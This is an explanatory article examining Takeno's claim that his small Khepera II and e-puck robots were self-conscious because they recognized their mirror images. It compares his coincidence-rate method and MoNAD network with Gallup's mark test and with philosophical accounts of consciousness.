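# Takeno's mirror robot and the claim that it was self-conscious

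## What was Takeno's robot, and what is a mirror test?

Takeno's mirror robot is a small wheeled machine that Junichi Takeno, a roboticist at Meiji University in Japan, and his co-authors programmed in the early 2000s to imitate whatever moved in front of it. They compared its behaviour in front of a mirror with its behaviour in front of other robots of the same make, and reported that it had recognized its own reflection. Takeno used the term "mirror image cognition" for the ability to recognize that the image in a mirror is oneself, and he called the robot conscious because it had shown this ability. The claim reached a wide public in December 2005 through Tracy Staedter's *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*, a story on the Discovery Channel's website.

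The robot was a Khepera II, a commercial model. Takeno's *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (2008) gives the fullest account of what it did. It detected its surroundings with infrared sensors and could drive forward, stop or back away. A neural network, which is a program of simple connected units that learns from examples, turned the sensor readings into motor commands so that the robot copied its partner's movements. The program also calculated how often the robot's action matched its partner's, which Takeno calls the coincidence rate, and a blue light came on at each match. When the rate passed a threshold, the program classed the partner as "self". The robot's mirror image passed the threshold, with a rate of about 70%, but an identical robot running its own copy of the program did not. The 100% in the title is Takeno's judgment of the recognition, not a rate he measured.

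### The people and the dates

Takeno was born in Tokyo in 1950 and received his doctorate in engineering from Meiji University in 1979. He taught there as a professor of computer science until March 2021, according to his publisher's biography, and now heads the Heuristics Science Research Institute. Before studying consciousness, he worked in mainstream robotics, on autonomous mobile robots and robot vision. He was also a guest professor at Karlsruhe in Germany at various times and a trustee of the Robotics Society of Japan. Keita Inaba co-authored the theory with him, Tohru Suzuki joined them for the robot experiments, and Takashi Komatsu worked with him on the later repeat.

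The main events run as follows.

- 11 June 2002: Takeno applies for a Japanese patent on a way to make a robot's consciousness.
- 2003: Inaba and Takeno, in *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness*, set out the theory at a conference; a journal version follows. They define consciousness as "consistency of cognition and behavior", by which they mean that nearly the same neurons serve both to recognize an action and to perform it.
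- August 2004: Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki present a paper on imitation by a "consciousness machine".
- 1 September 2004: the mirror experiments succeed. The date is Takeno's own, from the 2008 paper.
- 22 to 24 June 2005: at a conference in Bari, Italy, Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno (2005), in *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior*, report that a robot running their system can imitate.
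- 27 to 30 June 2005: at a conference in Espoo, Finland, Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki (2005), in *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, present the mirror experiments.
- 21 December 2005: Discovery News publishes Staedter's story.
- 1 August 2006: Takeno (2006), in *The Self-Aware Robot*, a booklet from his own institute's press, answers the reactions to that story.
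- December 2008: the journal paper appears, with Takeno as sole author.
- 2010: Komatsu and Takeno, in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot*, repeat the experiments with another small robot, the e-puck, and a larger network that includes modules for "feelings".
- 2013: Takeno publishes a book-length account, *Creation of a conscious robot* (2013). A second edition follows.

The theory came before the experiment, and the mirror was a way to test it. Inaba and Takeno noted that the study of consciousness had no equivalent of the Turing test, which judges whether a machine is intelligent by its conversation, and they planned to supply one. In their first design, a robot was to "converse" in patterns of light with several other robots and with its own reflection, and the test was whether it could tell the two kinds of conversation apart. By the time of the published experiments, movement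 had replaced the lights, and the robot drove back and forth in front of its partner.

### Gallup's mark test

Takeno got the idea of using a mirror from a well-known experiment on animals. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup reported in *Chimpanzees* (1970) that chimpanzees with long experience of mirrors could recognize their own reflections, but monkeys apparently could not. He described the procedure at more length in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977).

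Gallup gave young, wild-born chimpanzees, each alone in an otherwise empty room, a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as a strange chimpanzee, bobbing, calling and threatening. After two or three days they began to use the mirror on themselves instead: they groomed parts of the body they could not otherwise see, picked food from between their teeth and made faces. Gallup thought they clearly recognized themselves but doubted that colleagues would accept his impression, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetized each animal and painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear. After it recovered, he counted how often it touched the marked places, first without the mirror and then with it. Touches rose more than 25-fold with the mirror, and some animals looked at or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye.

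Most of the procedure is meant to rule out other explanations. The anaesthetic kept the chimpanzees from knowing that anyone had marked them. Gallup had tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no feel or smell, and he put it where no animal could see it without a mirror. He counted touches without the mirror to learn how often the chimpanzees would touch those places anyway. He also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and behaved as if they had met another chimpanzee, which suggests that the first group had learned something during their ten days with the mirror.

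The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in 1994 that the chimpanzees touched their faces more in the second count because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait until the animals have fully recovered. They also cite a later experiment in which chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones, which seems hard to explain by a general return of face-touching.

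*Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which describes programming a humanoid robot to touch a mark on its own face, sets out what an animal must do to pass the mirror test. The animal has to take the figure in the mirror to be itself. Someone who sees a stranger with a spot on the forehead, and checks her own forehead just in case, has not passed. The animal also has to notice that the mark does not belong there, which requires some idea of how its face normally looks. It must care enough to respond without prompting, and it must use the reflection to locate the mark on its own body and reach for it.

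Gallup and colleagues hold that the mark test only confirms what an animal already does with mirrors of its own accord, which matters for any machine built to pass the test. In 1981 the psychologist Robert Epstein and others trained pigeons to peck at marks on their bodies, and the pigeons then "passed". Gallup and colleagues compare this to coaching people in the answers to an IQ test, and point out that the pigeons never went on to preen themselves in front of the mirror.

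### Contingency, the weaker cue

Besides looking like its owner, a mirror image moves exactly when its owner moves. When what one senses depends on one's own movements, psychologists call this contingency. For example, if a ribbon connects a baby's leg to a mobile above its cot, the mobile swings when the baby kicks. *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment* reviews studies in which babies of two and three months pick up the connection and change how they move their limbs to keep the mobile going. The mobile follows the baby's movements about as closely as a reflection would, but nobody supposes that the baby sees the mobile as itself.

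Infants can tell early on whether what they see matches their own movements, but they begin to touch a mark on their face in front of a mirror only at about 18 to 24 months. Filippetti and Tsakiris (2018), in *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, review this work and warn that an infant who detects such a match may not recognize the moving body as its own. They also describe an experiment in which children aged two to four saw themselves on video after a three-minute delay, so the image no longer moved with them. Only the four-year-olds reached for a sticker on their own bodies to any significant degree. Video may be harder for small children than a mirror, but the result suggests that many younger children rely on the match in movement.

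Contingency may still matter for self-recognition. Hoffmann and colleagues think that "the image moves as I move" may be a more effective route to "it's me in the mirror" than a stored picture of oneself, because it avoids the difficulty of matching views from different angles and distances. It would be only the first step in the mark test.

### What Takeno's robot did not do

Takeno's own description of the experiment shows that the robot wore no mark, did nothing to its own body, and ran a program that compared movements. The Meiji experiment bears on the first of the steps that Hoffmann and colleagues list, taking the figure in the mirror to be oneself, but only through movement. It offers no evidence that the robot had any idea of its appearance, could notice a change in it, or could use a reflection to learn something about itself.

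Takeno left appearance out for a reason. He observes that nobody has ever seen their own face directly, and concludes that a robot built to study mirror image cognition must not start with complete information about itself. This constraint is fair, but Gallup's chimpanzees also started without that information and acquired it from the mirror. Takeno describes no stage at which his robot learned what it looked like.

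The omission is awkward for Takeno's wider argument. He cites Gallup's test and the species reported to have passed it, and he holds that recognizing oneself in a mirror points to self-consciousness. His reason is that people use mirrors to dress and put on makeup. Those are actions on one's own body guided by the reflection, which the mark test checks for and the robot never performed.

### Three things that "conscious" can mean

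Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself. Gallup distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it, and counts only the second as self-consciousness. He and his colleagues later defined it more simply as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. Inaba and Takeno similarly describe it as the state of realizing what we do. Self-consciousness requires more than reacting differently to signals one has caused. A speakerphone does this when it removes the sound of its own loudspeaker from what its microphone picks up, but it has no awareness of itself.

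The other two senses come from the philosopher Ned Block, who calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" in *Some Concepts of Consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to hear a sound coming from the left. Information is access-conscious when it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech. Block illustrates access consciousness with blindsight, a condition in which damage to the first visual area of the brain leaves patients with apparent holes in their field of view. They say they see nothing there, yet when pressed they can often guess correctly whether the experimenter showed an X or an O. The information reaches them, but they cannot freely reason or act on it, so Block does not count it as access-conscious. In an interview with Neil Manson, he listed self-consciousness as a further item, scientifically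 separate from both.

Animal research gives some reason to distinguish being conscious from passing the mark test. *Through the looking glass* (2022), a paper on dolphins and mirrors, notes that carrion crows show the same behavioural and electrical signs of conscious perception that researchers use in humans, yet fail the test. Macaques show such signs too, but whether they can pass is disputed.

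Takeno's "consistency of cognition and behavior" matches none of these senses neatly, since it describes how a network is organized. A robot could satisfy it and have no experiences in Block's sense. Inaba and Takeno did try to account for experience. They proposed that a quale, the felt quality of something such as the redness of red, is a behaviour, or more precisely the memory of one. Block holds that phenomenal properties are distinct from any functional property, meaning any property definable in terms of a computer program, so on his view the proposal cannot be right. Functionalists, who think the mind consists entirely of such properties, could accept an identification of this general kind, but they would still want to know why this behaviour in this robot should involve a feeling.

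## How does the neural network imitate, and how does it decide what is "self"?

The robot's program consists of several copies of a small neural network that Takeno named the MoNAD, short for Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics. He calls a hierarchy of connected MoNADs a "conscious system", but using that name for the architecture doesn't establish that anything built that way is conscious. The MoNADs label what the robot and its partner are doing, and the program compares these labels to find matches.

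### One MoNAD, step by step

A MoNAD is a recurrent network, so some of its output at one moment becomes input at the next. Komatsu and Takeno describe the circuit in detail, and Akimoto and Takeno's *A Study of a Conscious Robot*, from the same 2010 conference, gives a second account.

1. The network receives a signal S from the sensors or from another MoNAD. It also receives M′, a copy of its own last motor command, and the label for what it recognized one step earlier. Takeno's group treats M′ as the robot's bodily sensation.
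2. These inputs feed a shared middle layer, which the group calls the "primitive representation".
3. The network computes a label, RL, for what it is recognizing now. RL describes the robot and its partner separately, for example "self forward, other forward".
4. The network copies RL into a second label, BL, which stands for what to do next. A higher-level MoNAD can put a different value there.
5. The network computes the motor command M. The motors carry it out, and a copy returns as M′ at the next step.

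In symbols:

RL = f(S, M′, BL)

BL = RL, unless a higher MoNAD supplies another value

M = g(S, M′, BL)

The network learns the functions f and g during training, and both use the middle layer. The BL in the first line comes from the previous step. Komatsu and Takeno have the motor command depend on the previous step's recognition, while Akimoto and Takeno have it depend on BL. Since BL normally holds a copy of RL, the two versions differ by at most one step of delay.

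Imitation follows from the copying in step 4. When the partner starts to drive forward, the sensor signal changes, the network labels the partner's action "forward", the label passes into BL, and the motors drive the robot forward. At the next step, M′ carries the information that the robot itself has just moved, which the network needs to interpret the new sensor reading.

The circuit therefore contains two loops, one that runs through the motors and back as M′, and another that runs through the labels without leaving the network. Akimoto and Takeno think the second loop lets a MoNAD generate "artificial inner thoughts and expectations", because it can keep computing from its own labels.

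Takeno's group emphasizes the middle layer most, where recognition and action meet. They modelled it on mirror neurons, cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Akimoto and Takeno write that this layer lets the system learn behaviours while recognizing and learn to recognize while behaving. That seems right in a limited sense, because training that adjusts the shared connections for one purpose also changes them for the other. But the same is true of any network in which one middle layer serves two outputs, and engineers build such networks for many ordinary tasks.

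Takeno also says the design can solve the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol inside a system comes to mean something in the world, because the network learns the relation between its surroundings and its labels. However, the group trains its networks by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input. The designers' examples therefore already fix the meaning of "forward". Whether that counts as a solution depends on whether a symbol can get its meaning from a teacher. Philosophers who raise the problem would probably ask what the label means to the robot.

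Akimoto and Takeno also give the group's central phrase, "consistency of cognition and behavior", a measurable form. They taught a small robot with a camera to advance on seeing green, stop on red and back up on blue. RL and BL each had five bits, three for the colour and two for the action. The network repeated its calculation until the error between the two labels fell below 0.0002, when they counted cognition and behaviour as consistent. Colours the robot had learned took three or four rounds, and black, which it had not learned, took five to ten. Since BL is normally a copy of the previous RL, the error shows whether the loop has stopped changing. The number of rounds gives the robot a usable signal that an input is unfamiliar, although the experiment tried only one unfamiliar colour.

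### The simulations of 2003

The design goes back to computer simulations that Inaba and Takeno ran before any mirror experiment. They wanted to know whether joining recognition and action in one network would slow learning. The network received three bits, such as 101, and had to output the result of a logical operation on them, with no movement involved. NOT turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when two inputs differ, and it is harder to learn because a network cannot compute it without a middle layer.

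They trained the networks by back-propagation, which compares a network's output with the correct answer and adjusts the connections slightly, working backwards from the output. Training ended when the average squared error fell below 0.01.

Inaba and Takeno used two three-layer networks, one representing cognition and the other behaviour. They joined them by making the output layer of the first the input layer of the second, which gave five layers in total. They then extended the chain to seven layers and fed its output back to the start.

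| Network | Task | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | XOR | 750 |
| 3 layers | NOT | 139 |
| 5 layers | XOR, then NOT | 750 |
| 5 layers | NOT, then XOR | 427 |
| 7 layers, no feedback | three partial or full NOTs | 171 |
| same, feedback threshold 1.2 | same | no convergence by 1,000 |
| same, feedback threshold 0.8 | same | 350 |
| same, feedback threshold 0.4 | same | 163 |

With XOR first, the NOT half could not finish learning early because its input came from the XOR half, which was still learning. The whole chain still needed no more steps than XOR alone. With NOT first, the chain finished in 427 steps, compared with 750 for XOR alone. Inaba and Takeno attribute this to lucky starting values, which made the NOT half's output happen to suit the learning of XOR.

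The seven-layer network imitates a situation robots constantly face, in which their actions affect what they sense next. Its three parts flip the even bit, then the odd bits, then all the bits, which returns the original input. For example, 101 becomes 111, then 010, then 101. Once the network has learned this, feeding its output back does no harm, because the output equals the original input. Before then, the feedback is wrong. Inaba and Takeno therefore let the feedback begin only when the difference between the returning output and the correct input had fallen below a threshold. A threshold of 1.2 let the feedback in too early, and learning never settled. At 0.8 it settled, but took twice as long as without feedback. At 0.4 it took 163 steps, compared with 171 without feedback.

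Inaba and Takeno conclude that uniting cognition and behaviour does not reduce learning efficiency and can improve it. Their evidence that it does not reduce efficiency is fair for tasks of this size, since they got the same result with other logical operators. Their evidence for an improvement is weaker, because they show only one training curve for each condition, and the length of back-propagation training varies with the connections' random starting values. That variation could easily explain a difference of eight steps in 171.

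These simulations do not bear on consciousness. XOR stands for "cognition" and NOT for "behaviour" only because Inaba and Takeno assigned them those roles, and nothing in the task requires the network to tell itself from anything else. Their theory also assumes that the two systems are made up of almost the same neurons, but the two halves of the five-layer network share only one layer. The simulations did show that a loop of this kind can learn, provided the feedback starts only once the network is nearly right.

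### How does an infrared reading become "the other moves forward"?

Takeno's group says that the imitation MoNAD "interprets the behavior of the other", but none of its openly available papers gives a rule for getting from the infrared signal to that interpretation. Such a rule would most likely appear in the fifty-page chapter on the architecture in Takeno's book, *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*.

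The gap matters because an infrared sensor of this type doesn't give a picture of the partner. It sends out light and measures how much comes back, so the reading mostly rises as a surface gets nearer. The program has to infer what the partner is doing from changes in that reading. Komatsu and Takeno list "information on the state of the mirror image" as an input alongside the information from external sensors, so another part of the program may have already classified the image's movement before the MoNAD received it.

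The best clue comes from outside the Meiji group. Shoubaky and Sharari (2014), in *Learning Efficiency of Consciousness System for Robot Using Artificial Neural Network*, describe a very similar system for the same model of robot, the Khepera II. They also call the module a "ModNAD", spell out the abbreviation in the same words and define consciousness by the same consistency. They do not cite Takeno, so their paper is evidence of how such a network can be trained, but does not prove that the Meiji group trained theirs that way.

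Shoubaky and Sharari trained their imitation module by back-propagation on 27 examples, and the error fell to about 0.01 within about 900 steps. They coded the actions in two bits: 00 for advance, 01 for stop and 11 for retreat. They coded the input in three bits: 000 for "both advance", 001 for "one advance", 010 for "both stop", 100 for "one retreat" and 111 for "both retreat". They, too, do not explain how they converted the sensor values into these codes.

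The five input codes do fit a simple scheme, however. If two robots face each other and move at the same speed, the gap between them can close fast, close slowly, stay the same, widen slowly or widen fast. The gap alone does not reveal who moved. Combined with the robot's own last action, M′, it does:

| Robot's own action | Gap closes fast | Gap closes slowly | Gap unchanged | Gap widens slowly | Gap widens fast |
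|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | partner forward | partner stopped | partner back | – | – |
| stop | – | partner forward | partner stopped | partner back | – |
| back | – | – | partner forward | partner stopped | partner back |

This table is a reconstruction, but it would account for the 27 training examples, since three actions by the robot, three by the partner and three values of the remaining input (the behaviour label) give 27 combinations. If the Meiji network worked in a similar way, it recognises the partner by, in effect, subtracting the robot's own movement from the change in the gap.

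In front of a mirror, such a scheme works only if the sensors measure the distance to the image, which shrinks twice as fast as the distance to the glass. If they measured the distance to the glass, a robot driving forward would classify its reflection as a partner standing still. The group's open papers report no calibration showing which distance the sensors measured.

Supervised training also means that the robot did not discover imitation. Akimoto and Takeno say they chose supervised training because their topic is how human consciousness functions. But Takeno requires that a mirror robot explain how infants come to recognize their reflections, and neither the training method nor the fixed decision rule explains this.

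### The three modules and the lamps

For the mirror experiments, Takeno connected three MoNADs. The imitation MoNAD identifies the partner's behaviour and signals the motors to copy it. The distance MoNAD signals them to back away when the partner is near and to advance when it is far. The settlement MoNAD sits above both and restricts what they do. Takeno describes the three as simple versions of reasoning, feelings and association. He says the settlement MoNAD is not a homunculus, a little controller inside the head that does the real thinking, because its behaviour depends on input from the lower modules. He does not explain how it weighs the two modules' instructions against each other.

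The distance MoNAD does more than prevent accidents, because a robot that only imitated would get stuck in front of a mirror. If it drove forward, it would detect its image driving forward, copy that, and continue until it hit the glass. If it stopped, its image would stop too, and the robot would copy it by staying still. Something other than imitation has to start each change of direction, and of the three modules, only the distance MoNAD has its own instruction that could do this.

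Coloured lights on the robot showed the labels. According to Staedter, two red lights came on when the robot performed behaviour it considered its own, and two green ones when it registered the behaviour of the other. Takeno describes an "LED controller" that compared the labels in the imitation MoNAD and lit the blue lamp at each match.

### The rule for "self"

The coincidence rate is a simple percentage:

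coincidence rate = 100 × (steps on which the two actions agree) ÷ (all steps)

The threshold for "self" is 60%. Takeno took the figure from a second robot that he had wired to obey the first, because he reasoned that such a robot is like a part of the first one's body. He does not state how many steps the program counts over. He also writes in one place that the rate must exceed the threshold and in another that it need only reach it.

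The idea behind the rule is older than the robot experiments. In 2003, Inaba and Takeno asked how a person watching a hand in a mirror could know whose hand it was, given that the same circuit handles both cases. They conjectured that we recognize the movement as our own when the information we take in differs little from the information we use to act, and as someone else's when it differs a lot.

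The 60% rule is a rough version of this conjecture, which concerns a difference within the circulating information that can be larger or smaller at any moment. The rule classes each moment as a match or a mismatch and then averages, so a partner that backs away while the robot drives forward counts the same as one that merely stops. As Takeno describes it, the comparison uses the labels after the network has computed them, so the decision seems to come from ordinary counting applied to the recurrent circuit's output.

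The following example applies the rule to ten steps in front of a mirror. It uses invented readings and assumes that the robot copies what it read one step earlier unless the distance MoNAD intervenes.

| Step | Robot's action | Reason | Image's action as the robot reads it | Blue light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | starting action | forward | on |
| 2 | forward | copies step 1 | forward | on |
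| 3 | back | too close to the mirror | stop | off |
| 4 | stop | copies step 3 | stop | on |
| 5 | stop | copies step 4 | back | off |
| 6 | back | copies step 5 | back | on |
| 7 | back | copies step 6 | back | on |
| 8 | forward | too far from the mirror | forward | on |
| 9 | forward | copies step 8 | stop | off |
| 10 | stop | copies step 9 | stop | on |

The actions agree on seven steps out of ten, so the coincidence rate is 70% and the program classes the image as "self". A real reflection moves with the robot at every step, so the robot must have misread its image in all three mismatches. These errors also affect what the robot does, since it stops at step 4 only because it misread its image at step 3. One more misreading would lower the rate to 60%, which is still enough under the "60% or above" wording, but two more would lower it to 50%, and the program would class the robot's own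 reflection as "other".

A partner that moves independently produces mismatches for a different reason. On the same assumption, the robot copies it one step late, so the two disagree whenever the partner changes its action. If the partner changed at every step, the rate of agreement would be near zero even with perfect sensors and imitation. If it kept driving forward for a long time, the rate would approach 100%. The rate therefore depends on how often the partner changes its action, as well as on which partner the robot faces.

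Takeno describes no change in the robot's behaviour once the program has decided. In a July 2018 Meiji University article, *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness*, he explains that the robot takes its reflection for another because the reflection has no connection to its body, and that it "will never change this perception". An added program records, as "special information", that the robot cannot distinguish the image's movement from its own. The robot therefore still classes the image as other, though a special one, and his 2008 paper similarly calls the image a special "other" that seems to be part of the robot's body. On both accounts, "self" in the 60% rule means a partner whose movements agree with the robot's often enough.

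### The version with "feelings"

In the 2010 experiments, Komatsu and Takeno replaced the distance and settlement modules with a larger system of six MoNADs for the e-puck robot.

| Module | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Imitation | the behaviour of the mirror image, and the matching action |
| "Pain" | whether the robot has collided with the mirror |
| "Solitude" | whether the robot has moved so far away that it has lost its image |
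| "Pleasant" and "unpleasant" (two modules) | a state based on the pain and solitude signals, or on whether the imitation succeeded |
| Association | a combination of the imitation and feeling signals, which goes back down to the other modules and selects the next action |

The "pain" and "solitude" modules serve the same function as the old distance MoNAD. They mark the limits of the range in which the robot can keep imitating, with "pain" at the mirror and "solitude" at the far end. The e-puck had a touch sensor on its front to detect collisions. In Shoubaky and Sharari's version, the robot and its image advance together until the robot hits the mirror. The collision produces a "pain" signal, which raises the output of the discomfort module. The association module then sends the label "retreat" down to the imitation module in place of "advance". In the circuit described earlier, this corresponds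 to overwriting BL.

The robot's "pain" module has four levels, coded as 000 for none, 100 for a little, 011 for pain and 111 for "lots of pain". The modules for feelings have no motor output of their own. Each learned from 32 examples, and the association module learned from 72.

The trigger for "pain" differs from one design to another. In Komatsu and Takeno's robot it is a collision. In Shoubaky and Sharari's it is an error in motor control, which grows when something slows the wheels below their set speed. In Akimoto and Takeno's colour experiment, the "pain" light came on when the network needed too many rounds to identify what the camera showed. Takeno's 2018 article proposes a general principle that a robot feels pleasure when information flows smoothly and discomfort when it stagnates, which covers some of these cases. In each design, the designers chose a condition the robot should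 avoid or flag and named it after a feeling.

Komatsu and Takeno say these modules let the robot avoid disturbances "consciously", but they also report that it changed its behaviour only after encountering one. This is expected from the circuit, because the "pain" signal starts with the collision. They hope a later version will learn to anticipate disturbances.

In the larger system, the e-puck calculated coincidence rates as before. Komatsu and Takeno compare these rates for different partners but state no threshold for "self".

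## What did the mirror experiments do and find?

The group's papers of 2005, 2008 and 2010 describe two sets of mirror experiments. The 2005 and 2008 papers both describe the first set, done with the Khepera II in September 2004. In 2008 Takeno cited the 2005 paper for these experiments and for the rate of about 70%, so he was reporting the earlier result, not a replication. The 2010 paper reports new runs with the e-puck.

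In each condition, a self robot faced a different partner and imitated it, while its own program counted how often the two actions agreed. The experimenters report no separate count, for example from a video, so each rate is the agreement that the self robot's program recorded.

### The four conditions of 2005

A reflection always does what the robot does. But Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki point out in *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* that another individual might also match the robot's actions, either by copying it on purpose or by happening to make the same movements. They set up four conditions to tell these cases apart. Raúl Arrabales summarizes the paper in *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, a post on the machine consciousness website Conscious Robots, and explains what drove each robot.

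| Partner | What drove it | Purpose of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | the self robot's own movements | the case the robot has to identify |
| Other robot | its own copy of the conscious system | deliberate copying |
| Controlled robot | commands from the self robot, sent by cable | a partner that obeys the self robot |
| Random robot | automatic movements | agreement by coincidence |

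The abstract of the 2005 paper names the two rival explanations without assigning them to conditions, so the last column is partly an inference.

The other robot has to detect a movement before copying it, which should make it late and lower the rate. The controlled robot is harder to distinguish from a reflection because it gets its command directly, at nearly the same moment as the self robot acts. The controlled robot doesn't correspond to any rival explanation in the abstract, and was probably meant to stand for a part of the self robot's own body, as in the 2008 paper.

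The random robot does not respond to the self robot, but the two would still agree some of the time because the self robot imitates whatever is in front of it. This condition would therefore show how much agreement the self robot's imitation can produce alone.

Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki say that comparing the mirror with the other conditions, using "a given evaluation method", rules out both rival explanations. Their abstract does not specify the method or give any rates. Conscious Robots reports an accuracy of 70% but gives no figures for the other partners.

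Staedter's December 2005 news story describes two of the runs. In one, the self robot moved forward, stopped and backed up, and an identical robot did the same. Staedter does not say whether a cable or its own program drove the second robot. In the other run, the self robot and its reflection moved forward and back together, and the blue lights came on less often than in the other experiments. This seems to conflict with the 2008 paper, in which the blue light marks each match and the mirror image has the highest rate of matches. Staedter may have misunderstood the researchers, or the lamp may have stayed lit through a long series of matches and so flashed less often than when it kept going on and off. Takeno does not address the discrepancy in the 2008 paper.

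### The Khepera II results

In the 2008 paper, Takeno treats the mirror experiments as the last of five stages. The first four were to define consciousness, turn the definition into a conceptual model, turn that into a neural network and install the network in a robot. He writes that he performed several experiments with the robot and that three of them together give a complete physical explanation of mirror image cognition. He does not mention the random robot.

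In the first experiment, the self robot imitated its own image in a mirror that reflected 98% of infrared light. Takeno puts the figure for household mirrors at about 85%. A duller mirror would return a weaker signal to the sensors and could make the image seem farther away than it was. Takeno had listed imperfect mirrors among the things a mirror robot must cope with, since no real mirror gives a perfect image.

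In the second experiment he replaced the mirror with the controlled robot, which faced the self robot and was connected to it by control cables. The controlled robot ran only a simple reflex program that carried out whatever command arrived. The self robot imitated the controlled robot, so it copied movements that it had commanded. For example, when the self robot drove forward, the command went down the cable, the controlled robot drove forward too, and the self robot registered this movement and imitated it. A mirror creates the same loop without the cable. Takeno's video of this run had the file name "Part of Body".

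In the third experiment, Takeno reused the second machine. He took off the cables, deleted the reflex program and installed the conscious system, which turned the "controlled robot" into the "other robot". The two robots now had the same hardware and software, apart from small individual differences, and each imitated the other. Reusing the machine was sensible, because its wheels, motors and sensors were the same in both experiments and so cannot explain a difference in the results.

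The coincidence rates were about 70% for the mirror image, about 60% for the controlled robot and about 50% for the other robot. Takeno writes that the values changed "without intersecting one another". He seems to have followed the rates over time and found that their order never changed, but he prints no graph of them. He offered videos of the first two experiments and promised to keep them online until 2013.

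Takeno's conclusion depends mainly on the order of the three rates. The mirror image always scored higher than the controlled robot, whose rate he used as the threshold for "self". He infers that the image is "closer to the self than a part of the self". He limits the claim of 100% recognition to robots with the same "normalized functional specifications", which appears to mean robots of the same type and ability.

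### Takeno's explanation: more complex partners

All three partners were Khepera II robots or the image of one, so Takeno had to explain why their rates differed. He attributes the differences to each partner's "complexity", which he defines by its physical properties and functions. More complex partners had lower rates.

The mirror image is the simplest partner, with a body identical to the self robot's. Takeno considers it slightly more complex than the self robot because the mirror never reflects perfectly and outside disturbances can affect the infrared sensors. He concludes that, because of such interference, the rate can never reach 100%, even in front of a mirror.

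The controlled robot doesn't depend on a mirror, so one of these sources of error disappears. But Takeno adds three others:

- its wheels meet different friction on the floor;
- its motors and sensors differ slightly from the self robot's, which he calls the robot's "personality";
- it carries the reflex program.

The first two factors are easy to understand as causes of mismatch. If both robots receive the command to drive forward and one slips, the self robot may register its partner as having stopped. Takeno does not measure how much each factor contributes, but he judges that their combined effect is greater for the controlled robot than for the mirror image.

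The other robot has the same body as the controlled robot but runs the conscious system, a more complicated program than the reflex. Takeno attributes the fall from 60% to 50% mainly to this added "functional" complexity. He does not explain how a more complicated program in one robot reduces its agreement with another. A plausible explanation is that the other robot has its own sensors and distance module, so it can misread the self robot or change direction independently.

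When Takeno took off the cables and changed the program, he also ended the self robot's control over its partner. The ten-point drop could therefore come entirely from the loss of control, not from complexity. He could have separated the two by keeping the simple reflex program and having something other than the self robot send it commands. The random robot of 2005 might have served this purpose, if its program was simple.

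### The repeat with e-puck robots

In 2010, Komatsu and Takeno wanted to know whether the mirror result depended on the type of robot, and how far a robot would go on treating a part of its body as its own. They used e-puck robots with the six-module network. Three of their four experiments followed the earlier ones, with a mirror image, a controlled robot and another robot running the conscious system. The fourth was new. It used a controlled robot again, but they delayed the signals in the cable so that its commands arrived late, and kept everything else the same.

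The self robot measured a coincidence rate of about 95% with its mirror image and about 76% with the controlled robot. The controlled robot's rate fell to about 36% with the delay, and the other robot's rate was about 49%. If the 60% threshold from the Khepera II applied here, the mirror image and the controlled robot without the delay would count as "self" and the remaining two as "other".

They also describe how three of the runs developed:

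- With the mirror, the robot made some false detections at the beginning. After that the imitation continued steadily, and the robot never lost its image.
- With the controlled robot, the rate was for a time higher than with the mirror. It then fell gradually, because the movements of the two robots drifted apart and the self robot began to misread its partner.
- With the delayed robot, the rate fell continually.

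They give no such description for the other robot.

So the rates crossed in 2010, whereas Takeno had reported in 2008 that they did not. The timing of the errors may be enough to explain the crossing. Suppose the program calculates each rate over all steps since the start. For example, with invented figures, if the robot misreads its mirror image five times in the first 20 steps and never again, the rate for the mirror image is 75% after 20 steps and 95% after 100. If it makes no errors with the controlled robot in the first 20 steps and 24 spread evenly over the next 80, the rate for the controlled robot falls from 100% to 76%. The mirror-image rate becomes the higher of the two a little before step 40.

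Komatsu and Takeno do not say whether they calculated the rate over all steps since the start or over a short stretch of recent steps. A rate since the start can keep falling after a good beginning even if later errors occur at a constant frequency, whereas a rate over recent steps falls only if errors become more frequent. They also do not make clear whether the reported 95%, 76%, 36% and 49% are final values or averages.

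### What the delay did

The delay produced the lowest rate in any of the experiments, lower even than the rate for a robot that had, in the group's sense, a mind of its own. Komatsu and Takeno conclude that delay is an important factor in how the robot distinguishes itself from others. They do not say how long the delay was or why its effect was so strong.

One possible reason lies in the circuit, if the robot copies what it registered one step earlier, as in the worked example in the previous section. Suppose both robots are driving forward and the self robot backs away after a collision. If the cable delays commands by one step, the controlled robot is still driving forward at that moment. At the next step the controlled robot backs away, but the self robot has copied its partner's earlier forward motion and is driving forward again. Their actions then differ at every step until something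 interrupts them. Without the delay, both would have backed away together.

Two robots that imitate each other can fall into the same pattern, since a robot that copies perfectly but one step late behaves exactly like a controlled robot with a one-step delay. This may be why the rates for the delayed robot and the other robot are both so far below the remaining two. The other robot's own "pain" and "solitude" modules can change what it does, so it could sometimes break the pattern, which might explain why its rate is higher than the delayed robot's. This last explanation is a guess, and the group published no step-by-step record to test it against.

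The result doesn't fit the 2008 explanation well. A cable delay hardly makes the partner more complex, and the other robot ran the full six-module system, yet the delayed robot scored 13 points lower. Komatsu and Takeno do not mention complexity in the 2010 paper. They could count the delay as a form of complexity, but then the word would mean little more than anything that lowers the rate.

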